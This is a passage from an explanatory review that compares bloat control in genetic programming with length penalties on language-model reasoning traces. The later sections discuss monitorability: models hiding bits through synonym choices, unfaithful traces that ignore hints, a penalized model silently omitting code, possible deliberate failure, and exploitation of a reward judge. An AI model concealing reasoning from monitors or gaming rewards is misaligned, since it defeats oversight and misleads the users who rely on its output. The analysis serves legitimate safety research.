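This last problem closely fits the definition of bloat because it slightly rewards growth and makes larger improvements less likely. Its designers built it that way, so it proves that bloat can ruin a search but not that it often does.

Results on sorting show that the form of the pressure matters too. The task is to put n numbers in order, and researchers have analysed five measures of how well sorted a list is. With three of them, the one-change-at-a-time algorithm can get stuck forever from some starting trees, even with lexicographic pressure. An algorithm that treats size as a second objective succeeds in polynomial time with all five, because it keeps smaller, less sorted lists and can build on them. However, this algorithm appears to be slower on MAJORITY, where the known bound on its running time is about n times the bound with lexicographic pressure.

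None of these algorithms uses crossover, and these problems score the leaves of a tree without running it as a program. The theorems are therefore more useful for explaining how parsimony pressure can fail than for predicting what happens in ordinary runs.

### Does the penalty remove inert code first?

A linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount, c, from a program's fitness for each node. Deleting an inert node therefore raises the program's adjusted fitness by c, while deleting a useful node raises it only if the node was contributing less than c. Among versions of the same program, the one with the least inert code has the highest adjusted fitness, so selection removes inert code first.

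But selection can only choose between programs that exist. In the multiplexer example, a perfect program with 20 nodes loses to a single node when c is 2, although a clean version with 10 nodes would have won. If crossover hasn't yet produced the clean version, the penalty removes the useful code along with the clutter. This is most likely early in a run, when good programs are rare and shorter versions of them haven't had time to evolve.

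The penalty also applies equally to code that will never be useful and code that isn't useful yet. In the MAJORITY variant, removing the first two copies of a variable leaves the score unchanged, but the search has to add them before it can reach the solution. The inert nodes of Cartesian programs are a more realistic example, because they can build up changes before a mutation connects them.

Silva's figures give some indirect evidence of what penalties remove in practice. On the parity problem, no run found a solution and stopped early, so every method used its whole budget of nodes. Runs with the fixed depth limit used it up in 48 generations, and runs with the linear penalty in 130, so the average tree under the penalty was about 63% smaller. Under the depth limit, 28.4% of the code in a typical program was inviable (inert in the strict sense) at the end of a run. Even if the penalty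 had removed all of that code, most of the reduction must have come from removing other code.

The rest may have been code that was removable but not inviable, such as an added zero, or code that did something. Fitness on this problem was about the same with and without the penalty, so any useful code that disappeared contributed little to fitness. The poorer results on the 11-multiplexer hint that the penalty may have done more harm there. Only 11.5% of that code was inviable, which left less for the penalty to remove safely.

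The share of inviable code varied widely under the same depth limit, from 1.8% on the polynomial to 78.7% on the ant problem. A fixed penalty per node could therefore remove mostly dead code on one problem and mostly live code on another. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure effective code separately, with and without each kind of pressure, at equal fitness.

### Do smaller programs do better on new inputs?

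A program overfits when it does well on the inputs used to score it and poorly on others. Many researchers have hoped that controlling bloat would also reduce overfitting, because a long program has more room to store quirks of the training data. For example, *Tarpeian Bloat Control and Generalization Accuracy* (2005) raises the possibility that the Tarpeian method acts as a kind of Occam's razor, the principle that favours simpler explanations.

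Shrinking a program may not reduce overfitting. Deleting an intron doesn't change the program's behaviour, so it can't change how the program does on new inputs. Shrinking affects overfitting only if it removes effective code, or code that was inert on the training inputs but active on others.

A program's size is also a poor guide to how smooth its output is. The expression sin(1000 × x) has four nodes and oscillates more than 300 times between x = −1 and x = 1. The expression x + 0 + 0 + … + 0, with fifty zeros, has 101 nodes, but its graph is a straight line. Dabhi and Chaudhary distinguish a program's structural complexity, such as its number of nodes, from its behavioural complexity, such as how smooth its output is. One measure of behavioural complexity is the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates the output well.

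According to their survey, the work that introduced this measure also found that bloat and overfitting are independent, so eliminating one does not necessarily eliminate the other. The survey elsewhere repeats the older view that programs tend to generalise less well as they grow. Both can be true, because a penalty strong enough to remove effective code may also remove code that fits noise. But small programs need testing on new inputs just as much as large ones.

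### Size and readability

Researchers often list readability among the benefits of controlling bloat, but they have seldom measured it. All the methods in this section target size or depth. Silva's comparison reports success rates, tree sizes, fitness and the resources each run used, and Luke and Panait's comparison covers size and fitness. Neither tested whether people could explain what the evolved programs did or find a mistake in them.

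Removing a thousand inert nodes surely makes a program easier to read, but the link between size and readability is less clear among programs that are already small. Written with only addition and multiplication, x⁴ + x³ + x² + x takes 19 nodes, while the equivalent (x² + 1)(x² + x) takes 11. A strong penalty on size would favour the second version, although many readers would recognize the pattern more easily in the first.

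Node counts also depend on which functions the system provides. With multiplication alone, x⁴ takes seven nodes as x · x · x · x, but with a power function it takes three. In a doctoral thesis on genetic programming, Sambo (2022) objects to using size to measure complexity, partly for this reason. A penalty on size favors programs that are short in the chosen notation, but a person may find a longer version easier to follow.

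## Length penalties on reasoning traces

Developers penalize long reasoning traces mainly to save money and time, since a model has to compute every token it writes. Like most parsimony pressure, a length penalty is based only on a count, so it penalizes useful steps as well as inert ones. A penalty that leaves accuracy unchanged could still make traces less informative to the people who monitor them.

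### A reward for short correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a reward that later studies have reused:

R = accuracy × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number z is how many standard deviations a response's length is above the average length of correct responses to the same question. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), turns z into a number between 0 and 1. The strength of the penalty, α, is at least 0 and less than 1.

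Suppose the correct responses to a question average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, and α is 0.4.

| Response | z | sigmoid(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,500 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Right, 2,500 tokens | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Right, 4,500 tokens | 5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, any length | – | – | 0 |

A correct answer of any length scores at least 0.6, so it always outranks a wrong one. A linear penalty on program size, by contrast, can rank a perfect program below a tiny useless one.

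The penalty for extra tokens depends on how much the lengths of correct responses to a question vary. Here, 500 tokens above the average lower the score by 0.09. If the lengths vary ten times as widely on a harder question, 500 extra tokens lower it by only 0.01. The average also changes as the model does. If all the responses shrink by half, a response of the new average length again scores 0.80, and shorter ones still score more. The penalty therefore keeps favoring shorter responses, however short they become, as long as their lengths vary.

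Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty does not reduce accuracy under ideal conditions, where every question has a right response and training can set the probability of each response separately. Moving probability from a wrong response to a right one then always raises the reward. But under those conditions the best policy would write only the shortest right response, which for most questions is the bare answer. A real model often needs its trace to find the answer, and training on one question changes its responses to others, so the proof does not show that training a real model with the penalty will preserve accuracy.

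The training method can also undo the scaling of the penalty. Suppose two right answers score 0.71 and 0.89. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If α were 0.04, the scores would be 0.97 and 0.99, but the advantages would be the same. When every answer is right, the penalty acts at full strength no matter how small α is. Arora and Zanette left out the division for this reason. When they put it back, length fell quickly and accuracy dropped sharply.

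### Penalty designs and their counterparts

Most designs resemble one of the size controls in genetic programming.

| Length penalty | Nearest counterpart in genetic programming |
|---|---|
| Fixed price per token | Linear penalty on size |
| Price that adjusts towards a target length | Parsimony coefficient recalculated in each generation |
| Penalty only on questions the model has mastered | Lexicographic pressure, which uses size to break ties |
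| No reward for responses over a limit | Limit on depth or size |

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. By the 50th training step, the average response to grade-school problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. On these figures, the average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. The less accurate model earned a higher reward, so the fault lay in the penalty per token, as it does when a large parsimony coefficient fills a population with tiny programs.

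*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compares three strengths of length penalty in two designs. The stronger penalties shortened responses faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Early in training, longer responses tended to be wrong more often, so they could be shortened with little loss of accuracy. That correlation weakened as training continued, but the penalty stayed the same. In genetic programming, Poli and McPhee avoid this problem by recalculating the penalty coefficient.

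A fixed penalty on length also applies to wrong answers. If a model gets a hard question wrong in all eight attempts, every advantage would be zero without the penalty, but the penalty gives the shorter attempts positive advantages, so training shortens the model's wrong answers. This may be why training is more stable when only correct answers are penalized. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the cause of that result as an open question. Arora and Zanette's reward penalizes only correct answers, because it multiplies the penalty by accuracy, which is 0 for a wrong answer.

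Adaptive designs change the length penalty during training. One called ALP, which Nohara and colleagues tested, multiplies the per-token penalty on each question by the fraction of the model's answers that are correct. With eight answers per question, the penalty is eight times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once. The multiplier never falls below one eighth, so ALP still penalizes length on questions the model always gets wrong.

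*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a target length, increasing the length penalty while responses are longer than the target and reducing it while they are shorter. Poli and McPhee's formula also aims for a chosen size, but it calculates the necessary penalty coefficient directly. LEASH has to adjust its penalty during training because no simple rule predicts from a reward how long a language model's next responses will be. It shortened traces by an average of 60% on two models and remained competitive in accuracy.

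*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo et al., 2026) penalizes length only when all eight responses to a question are correct. Length then breaks the tie, much as it does under lexicographic pressure. Responses up to the median length keep the full reward of 1. Above the median, the reward falls linearly to 0 for the longest response. If the median is 2,000 tokens and the longest response has 4,000, a response with 3,000 tokens scores 0.5.

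A tie is weaker evidence here than in genetic programming. An evolved program normally gets the same score every time it runs on the same fitness cases, but eight right answers are only a sample of what a model might write. A model that is right 95% of the time gets all eight right in 66% of groups, and one that is right 90% of the time does so in 43%. The penalty can therefore keep shortening responses after the model has begun to make mistakes.

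The evidence on hard limits conflicts. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) reports that simple truncation, combined with several changes to the training method, cut length by over 70% and beat the accuracy of earlier approaches. One change was to normalize rewards over the whole batch, which should make it less common to divide by a tiny spread when every answer to a question is right. Li, Duo and colleagues found that truncating responses to mastered questions made training unstable, filled many responses with repeated text, and increased the average length. They set a separate limit for each question and used other training settings that differed from DLER's, so truncation alone may not explain the failure.

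*Correct Concise and Complete Multistage Training for Adaptive Reasoning* describes a reward that penalizes only the tokens after the first correct answer, a design with no close counterpart among size controls in genetic programming. Because it doesn't penalize the work that leads to the answer, it comes closer to a penalty on inert text. But it also penalizes every check that confirms a correct answer, which discourages checking in general.

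### How much accuracy the savings cost

Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with several values of α. The table shows the model's accuracy and average response length on three problem sets, from easiest to hardest.

| α | Grade-school problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens |
| 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 tokens | 92.3%, 3,259 tokens | 56.0%, 10,768 tokens |
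| 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 tokens |
| 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens |
| 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

The strongest penalty removed 92% of the tokens on grade-school problems but only 16% on AIME. Correct responses to easy problems vary more in length relative to their average, so training has proportionally shorter ones to reinforce. Accuracy also fell most on the easy problems, by about 11 percentage points. The differences on AIME are weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems.

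The size of the saving depends on the baseline. With α = 0.1, the model's average response on MATH-500 was 30% shorter than before this training (4,044 tokens), but 15% shorter than after training without a penalty (3,340 tokens). The researchers later attributed most of the shortening that occurred without a penalty to dividing by response length. When they removed the division, training without a penalty hardly changed the average length.

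Li, Duo and colleagues summarize their result as responses 20–40% shorter with comparable or higher accuracy. In their main run, on a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, accuracy on AIME problems fell as the responses got shorter:

| Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 37.5% | 2.7 |

Further training without the penalty restored accuracy but also most of the length. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, 15 steps of compression made responses 21% shorter, but after 145 steps of ordinary training they were only 10% shorter than at the start. After a second round, accuracy was over a point higher than at the start, but responses were only 3% shorter. The large reductions in length and the higher accuracy therefore came at different stages of training.

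Compressing responses to mathematics problems also shortened responses to other kinds of question. At one stage of the main run, responses to programming problems were 32% shorter and the score was 3.7 points higher. Some programs that had previously run past the length limit now fitted within it, so the gain doesn't show that the model's reasoning had improved.

When compression went on too long, accuracy always collapsed, and the model gave wrong answers immediately with no reasoning. Li, Duo and colleagues suggest that failing a question on purpose became worthwhile, because wrong answers incur no length penalty. But GRPO compares only responses to the same question, so a wrong answer still scores lower than any right one in its group. The researchers also point out that brevity spreads easily from one kind of question to another and that a group of eight wrong answers provides no training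 signal. Those two facts may be enough to explain the collapse, since nothing in the reward corrects brevity once it has spread to hard questions and every answer is wrong.

Shorter traces can be more accurate if the original ones were too long. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 5.3 points on AIME 2024 with 64% fewer tokens. Its reward has a step at a target length, which changes during training and is shorter for easy questions.

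Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length, which helps to reconcile these results. In one model, the peak appeared on mathematics with all three designs they tested, including ALP and Arora and Zanette's reward, and on programming problems with ALP. A penalty will raise accuracy if it brings an overlong trace closer to the peak, but lower it if the trace is already short. The peak did not appear in Qwen3-1.7B, where the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalized versions or slightly better.

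Voting makes up for scattered answers when traces are long, but not when they are too short. In three of the four cases that Nohara and colleagues illustrate, the shortest traces also gave scattered answers, but their most common answer was wrong more often. This suggests that the traces had lost useful work.

### Which text disappears

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) tested a length penalty of 0.000025 per character on an 8-billion-parameter model solving programming-contest problems. The penalty shortened the average trace by 8%, from 12,382 characters to 11,349. But the share of traces flagged by a classifier trained to detect reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. If the penalty had removed inert text first, that share should have fallen.

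Parekh and Goyal conclude that the penalty made the problem worse, but the difference is about 14 traces on 131 test problems, and the confidence intervals overlap. A language model's comparisons of pairs of traces also showed about as much padding with the penalty as without it. A safer conclusion is that this penalty did not remove inert text first. The penalty was mild, so a stronger one might have a different effect.

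They had more success with a reward that targeted the inert text directly. When flagged traces earned no reward, the flagged share fell to 7.6%, although the average trace was only 4% shorter. They used the same classifier to withhold rewards and to measure the flagged share, but a separate language-model judge also rated more of the traces as faithful. The model solved 18.3% of the test problems, four problems fewer than after ordinary training (21.4%).

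Penalized traces can keep their padding because training only compares responses that the model writes. If the shorter of two right answers is short because it skips a check, the reward favours skipping checks. In one example from Parekh and Goyal, the penalized model halved the length of its trace but kept reworking the same point. Its program started a running maximum at zero, although the right answer could be negative, and passed only 30% of the test cases. The unpenalized model's program passed all of them. Parekh and Goyal chose this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

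Checks and changes of direction become rarer under length penalties. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, a model's average number of backtracks per MATH-500 response fell from 19.14 to 6.39. Shorter traces can be expected to contain fewer backtracks, but in later experiments with the same reward, the word "wait" also became rarer per token on mathematics problems. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe the self-reflections their method removed as redundant, but that may be true only of the questions they tested.

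Length penalties can also change the style of reasoning traces. During compression, Li, Duo and colleagues saw Qwen3-30B-A3B begin to write in a "telegraphic" way, with fragments among the formulas such as "cosine even, sine odd", which is still easy for a person to understand. The model mostly returned to ordinary sentences once the penalty stopped, and the same thing happened in a second round. This is better evidence that the penalty causes the change than the shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2, because here the style changed within a single model as the penalty was applied and removed.

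A short trace can also be easier to read. When asked for 1 + 1, the model that Arora and Zanette started with wrote more than a page that brought in apples, Boolean algebra, Roman numerals and Euclid. After training with α = 0.4, it gave the same answer in three plain sentences.

### Whether traces mention hints

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B when the hint is present, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace would include the hint as a reason for the answer.

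Arora and Zanette searched reasoning traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and found that models trained with length penalties mentioned the hint less often. Two researchers who later tested the same models reached the opposite conclusion. They had a language model judge whether each trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model mentioned the professor's opinion but then wrote that it would reason independently, the trace no longer counted as faithful. By this stricter definition, faithfulness increased with the strength of the penalty. It also increased in two models they trained themselves with the same reward, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B.

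Both results can be true of the same model. In an invented example, 100 answers switch to the hinted option. Before training, 60 of their traces mention the hint, and 20 of those include a statement that the model relied on it. After training, the counts are 50 and 30. Measured faithfulness therefore falls under a keyword search but rises under the stricter test. Most of the text that disappeared was a mention of the hint followed by a claim to have set it aside.

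The stricter definition is closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness, because a trace is false if the model writes that it is ignoring a hint and then follows it. But a bare mention of the hint can still help someone monitoring the model, since it shows that the model noticed the hint.

Rates of mention also differed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. The researchers tried several positions before they could reproduce the earlier figures, and then matched all but one within the margin of error. In most of their own tests they put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers. Rates from studies that place the hint differently are therefore not comparable, even if the studies use the same model and definition.

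The change in length might explain the rise if traces of certain lengths were already more faithful. To check, the researchers applied Qwen3-4B's original faithfulness rate at each length to the trained model's mix of lengths. At the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the rise unexplained, because traces of the same length had also become more faithful. The researchers did not find out why.

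They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had significantly influenced them, phrasing the question in two opposite ways to cancel any tendency to say yes. Penalized models reported this influence more often, even when shown a trace written by the original model, so the effect isn't limited to what a model writes in its own traces.

These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the strongest penalties cut traces to about 15% of their original length. Traces shorter than that might have no room to mention a hint. The rates also cover only the questions on which the model switched its answer. If a penalty changes which questions those are, the rate can change even if the model writes just as openly about any given question.

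### Shortcuts

The same researchers found that penalized models were more likely to take shortcuts. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong cases, the trained model had considered whole paragraphs at once and found no errors.

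With about 100 attempts by each model, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so the penalty may not explain all of it. The trained model chose its method at the start of the trace, which suggests that it had learned to avoid long procedures and not just to trim sentences. Prompting it to think step by step brought back the original method.

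In other tasks, the user asked the model to move one function out of a section of code and return the complete revised code. On two of these tasks, the most heavily penalized model often stopped copying when it reached the place the function had come from, and left out the remaining code, none of which needed changes. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part did need editing, the model's performance recovered fully.

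A language model that read the traces could not detect that the code would be incomplete, because the decision to leave parts out didn't appear in them. A user would have to examine the answer to find out.

The penalty in these experiments covered the whole response, including the answer, so it directly rewarded the model for leaving out code. Penalizing only the trace would remove that incentive, but the model could then move its reasoning into the answer. Li, Duo and colleagues count the full response to prevent this.

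On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three penalized models also gave more terse refusals and fewer refusals with explanations, though how often they complied changed only slightly. Responses to 100 ordinary user requests showed no clear change in tone, coherence, invented facts or the amount of information.

### The argument over brevity

Some researchers oppose length penalties because they want models to write freely. A model that has learned to choose every word for brevity might use the same skill to choose words that avoid suspicion. A penalty also rewards packing more reasoning into each token, which could lead to text that people can't decode. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among several reasons to expect traces to become harder to monitor.

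Useless text can also be informative. In the loan experiment described earlier, a length penalty would probably have eliminated the whole trace, including the leftover remarks that gave some indication of what the model had considered earlier in training. But a penalty would also prevent readers from mistaking such remarks for the model's real reasons.

The main argument for length penalties is that a long trace has more room for hidden content. Suppose a model can hide one bit by choosing between two equally natural synonyms. To hide 100 bits in a trace of 10,000 words, it needs one such choice in every hundred words, which would be hard to notice. In a trace of 500 words, it needs one in every five, and the wording is more likely to look odd. A penalty therefore makes a long message harder to hide but offers little protection against a short one, because a single bit, such as whether to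 cheat on a task, fits into a trace of almost any length.

The experiments on length penalties address only part of this dispute. The telegraphic style shows that a penalty can make text denser, but the text was readable and the model wasn't hiding anything. Most of the training used mathematics problems, which give a model no reason to hide its reasoning. A more direct test would give a model an incentive to conceal something, train copies of it with penalties of different strengths, and measure how often a monitor detects the concealment in each copy.

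## Removing inert content afterwards, and rewarding readability directly

Parsimony pressure and length penalties both discourage length while a program is evolving or a model is training. Researchers can instead delete useless content afterwards or reward readability directly.

### Rewriting and pruning formulas

Algebraic simplification applies rules such as A − A → 0 and A × 1 → A. In *Numerical Simplification for Bloat Control and Analysis of Building Blocks*, Kinzett, Johnston and Zhang describe a system that works through each tree from the leaves to the root and applies every rule that fits. It compares branches by a numerical code computed from their contents. Because x + y and y + x get the same code, the system can reduce (x + y) ÷ (y + x) to 1.

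Someone has to write the rules. Javed and colleagues point out that when two rules fit the same branch, the order in which the system applies them can change the result. Rules also can't remove a term that is tiny but not zero.

Numerical simplification can delete branches whose values vary very little, or replace them with constants. While scoring a program, the system records the smallest and largest values each node produces. Suppose a branch varies only between 0.020 and 0.027, and the sum it feeds into is always −7.3 or lower. The branch's range, 0.007, is less than a thousandth of 7.3, so the system deletes the branch. It also replaces a branch that varies between 2.0000 and 2.0015 with the constant 2.00075.

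The test checks a deletion's effect only one level up. If the program later added 7.3 to that sum and divided by the result, the deleted 0.02 could matter a great deal. Kinzett and colleagues compare the method to lossy compression, which describes it better than Javed and colleagues' label, "exact".

Kinzett and colleagues simplified whole populations every four generations on three classification problems. On images of coins, both methods made the average program about 40% smaller, with little difference in classification error. The trees became thinner but hardly shallower. When crossover produced 85% of the children, programs still grew, but more slowly.

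### Random deletion in Push programs

Push is a programming language designed for evolution. Its programs are sequences of instructions, constants and blocks in parentheses, and an instruction that lacks its inputs does nothing. Almost any deletion therefore leaves a program that runs. Spector and Helmuth (2014), in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, use this property in a short procedure:

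1. Record the program's error on every fitness case.
2. Make a simpler copy. In 80% of attempts, delete one or two random pieces. In the other 20%, remove the parentheses inside a random piece.
3. Run the copy on all the fitness cases. Keep it if every error is unchanged, and otherwise go back to the previous version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 10,000 times.

Deleting two pieces at once lets the procedure remove pairs that cancel out, which single deletions would miss. The procedure can still get stuck when the only safe deletion involves three or more pieces.

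In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) tested this procedure and four variants on evolved programs that each passed every training case for one of 24 introductory programming problems. They simplified each program 100 times with each method, and on most problems the average size fell to half or less.

Simplification also raised the share of programs that passed every unseen test case from 65% to 76%. About a third of the simplifications of failing programs fixed them, while about 1.3% of the simplifications of good programs broke them. The risk varied between programs, and one that had worked on new inputs passed the unseen tests after only 37 of 100 simplifications with the original procedure.

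Algebraic rules could not have produced this improvement, because they leave a program's outputs the same on all inputs. Random deletion checks only the training inputs, so it can change the outputs on others. Suppose a leftover piece of code adds 1 to the answer when a list has more than 50 entries, and no training list is that long. Deleting it corrects the program on long lists without changing any training result. If the code had been necessary for long lists, deleting it would have broken the program on them, also without changing any training result. In these programs, harmful leftovers seem to have been much more common than useful ones.

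Some Push programs use the number of instructions waiting to run as a constant. An instruction that never runs can then be necessary because it adds to the count, whatever its content. Two of the variants could replace such an instruction with one that does nothing, much as researchers replace text in a trace with dots.

### During the run or after it

Simplifying during a run saves computation, but it can remove material that the search would have used. An instruction that does nothing in a Push program may become important in a child if a change earlier in the program supplies the inputs it needs. According to Javed and colleagues, several systems simplify only every few generations, or only some programs, partly to avoid harming the search.

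Simplification does not always cause this damage. Kinzett and colleagues tracked small subtrees through their runs and found that simplification destroyed some common ones but also created new ones. Their classification error results suggest that the gains and losses roughly balanced on the problems they tested.

Removing inert content after the run ends can't affect later evolution, because the finished program has no descendants. Helmuth and colleagues recommend this for all PushGP users. Their 10,000 simplification steps take as many program evaluations as ten generations with a population of 1,000, which adds little to a run of several hundred generations.

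The same distinction applies to reasoning models. A penalty during training can discourage a habit, such as checking its work, that would have become useful later. Shortening a trace after the model has answered can't affect what the model learns unless developers then train on the shortened traces.

### What an equal answer proves

Once a simplified program has passed its tests, the user can discard the original and run the simplified one. The simplified program may still fail on untested inputs, but anyone who reads it is reading the code that runs.

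A shortened trace can't replace the model in this way. A researcher can delete steps, let the model answer from what remains and confirm that the answer is the same. But because the model also computes internally, the remaining text may not contain the reason for the answer. Often the shortest trace that passes this test just states the answer, such as "The answer is 12", without explaining it.

A shortened trace can be more misleading than the original. In the loan task described earlier, suppose the model approves an applicant for being Canadian, but its trace discusses a steady job, savings and an address. Someone cuts the trace to "The applicant has a steady job, so approve", and the decision stays the same. The new trace is clear and passes the test, but the reason it states is wrong. To expose the error, a researcher would have to change the applicant's nationality, keep the job and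 see whether the decision changes. Shortening the trace can't reveal this because it leaves the applicant's details unchanged.

Deleting every step that a strong model can do without may also remove steps that a weaker model or a person needs to check the trace.

Summaries of traces have the same limits. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excludes GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers release only summaries of the traces. A good summary may be easier to read than the trace, but at best it reports the trace accurately, and the trace may omit the real reason for the model's answer.

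A stronger check exists for formulas. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) describes a method that translates a language model's explanation of a formula back into a formula and compares it with the original. This works because the formula is the whole computation. Translating a summary of a reasoning trace back into a trace could show that the summary left something out, but not that the original trace left out part of the model's computation.

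### Learning what people find readable

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested readability by asking people questions about formulas, rather than using size as a proxy. They collected 334 survey responses, each with eight multiple-choice questions. Some questions asked for a formula's approximate output, such as (5x + 1) ÷ cos(y − 3.14) when x = 8 and y = 6.28 (about −41). Others asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it is always defined.

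The researchers grouped similar formulas and multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence. They then fitted a simple model to the results, as a percentage:

interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and the last term counts how many are applied directly to the result of another. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9, because it adds two nodes and one operation. The formula sin(cos(x)) has three nodes and scores 66.2, if its nesting counts once, while a sum of fifteen variables has 29 nodes and scores 66.3. Size alone predicts readability poorly here because it gives a sine and a plus sign the same weight.

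The model was fitted to just 73 grouped data points and explains only about half of the variation in the survey scores, so it is a rough guide. The comparison with a sum of fifteen variables may stretch it too far.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the model as a second objective in genetic programming, alongside accuracy, and compared it with minimizing size. Among the most accurate formulas from each run, those evolved with the model had significantly lower errors on new data than those evolved to be small in nine of 13 data sets. They were often longer but used fewer non-arithmetic operations. The researchers judged them to be at least as readable, but did not test this with people.

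In a follow-up study, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), 61 engineering students repeatedly chose which of two formulas was more interpretable while evolution was running. A small neural network learned each student's preferences and steered the search towards them. On average, the networks ranked formulas similarly for different students, though some pairs of students disagreed considerably.

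At the end, students compared the personalized formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from runs that had minimized size. They had little preference between simple formulas. Among more complex ones, they preferred the personalized formulas on a housing data set but slightly preferred the size-minimized ones on a credit data set, where even the complex formulas used only arithmetic. Size therefore seems to be an adequate measure of readability when all the parts of a formula are about equally hard to understand.

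The survey tested whether people could use a formula correctly, while the follow-up asked students which formula looked clearer without telling them what the variables meant. A formula can look clear without giving any insight. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examined readable rules that language models had evolved for packing items into bins, and concluded that, for two of the rules, nobody could have predicted from the code that they would beat a standard method.

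### Rewarding readable traces

DeepSeek-AI used several methods to make R1's traces more readable than R1-Zero's. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included traces from R1-Zero that human annotators had filtered and corrected.

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward:

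language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

A trace of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language earns a language reward of 0.95. If every response to a question is correct and properly formatted, even a small difference in this reward has a strong effect under GRPO, as a small length penalty does.

DeepSeek-AI tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued, and that with it, the share of words in the target language stayed stable. The model trained with the reward did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at programming. This test doesn't establish how much the reward would affect a larger model's performance.

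The test also shows that later training can move a model away from the good starting point that readable examples give it. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned from the same readable examples as R1 in supervised training, yet its traces became more mixed under reinforcement learning alone.

The language reward corrects only one visible fault. A trace that repeats the same English sentence fourteen times still receives the full reward, as does one that uses "watchers" in a private sense. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a model might do better if it could reason in any language and have the result translated afterwards. That would remove the language reward's pressure on the trace. A reader who knew both languages could check the translation against the original, but the translation could be no more faithful to the model's reasoning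 than the original trace was.

A broader reward needs a judge, which a model can learn to exploit. When DeepSeek-AI used a learned model to reward helpfulness, results on programming-contest problems eventually fell while the reward kept rising. The company therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. A readability judge could be exploited in the same way, by text that scores well without being easier to follow.

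### Legibility to a weaker model

One way to make a judge harder to fool is to train it against deception. In prover-verifier games, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, judges them. The verifier has to learn to reject wrong solutions from a prover that is trying to mislead it. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues reported that these games made the models' outputs more legible.

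Later work has extended the idea to reasoning traces. Roytburg and colleagues dropped the deception and measured whether a weak model can make use of a strong model's trace. They give the weak model the opening part of a trace, let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens and check its answer, then repeat this with longer and longer openings. This gives two measures:

- First-order transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy over all these openings. If it is right 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time after each successive quarter of the trace, the score is 50%.
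- Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the points at which the weak model first gets the answer right are spread along the traces. The score is low if they cluster in one place, for example because the decisive step always comes at the end.

They also measured length, repetition and the number of backtracks. The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. The weak models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. The table ranks six of the 12 models, where 1 is the best or shortest.

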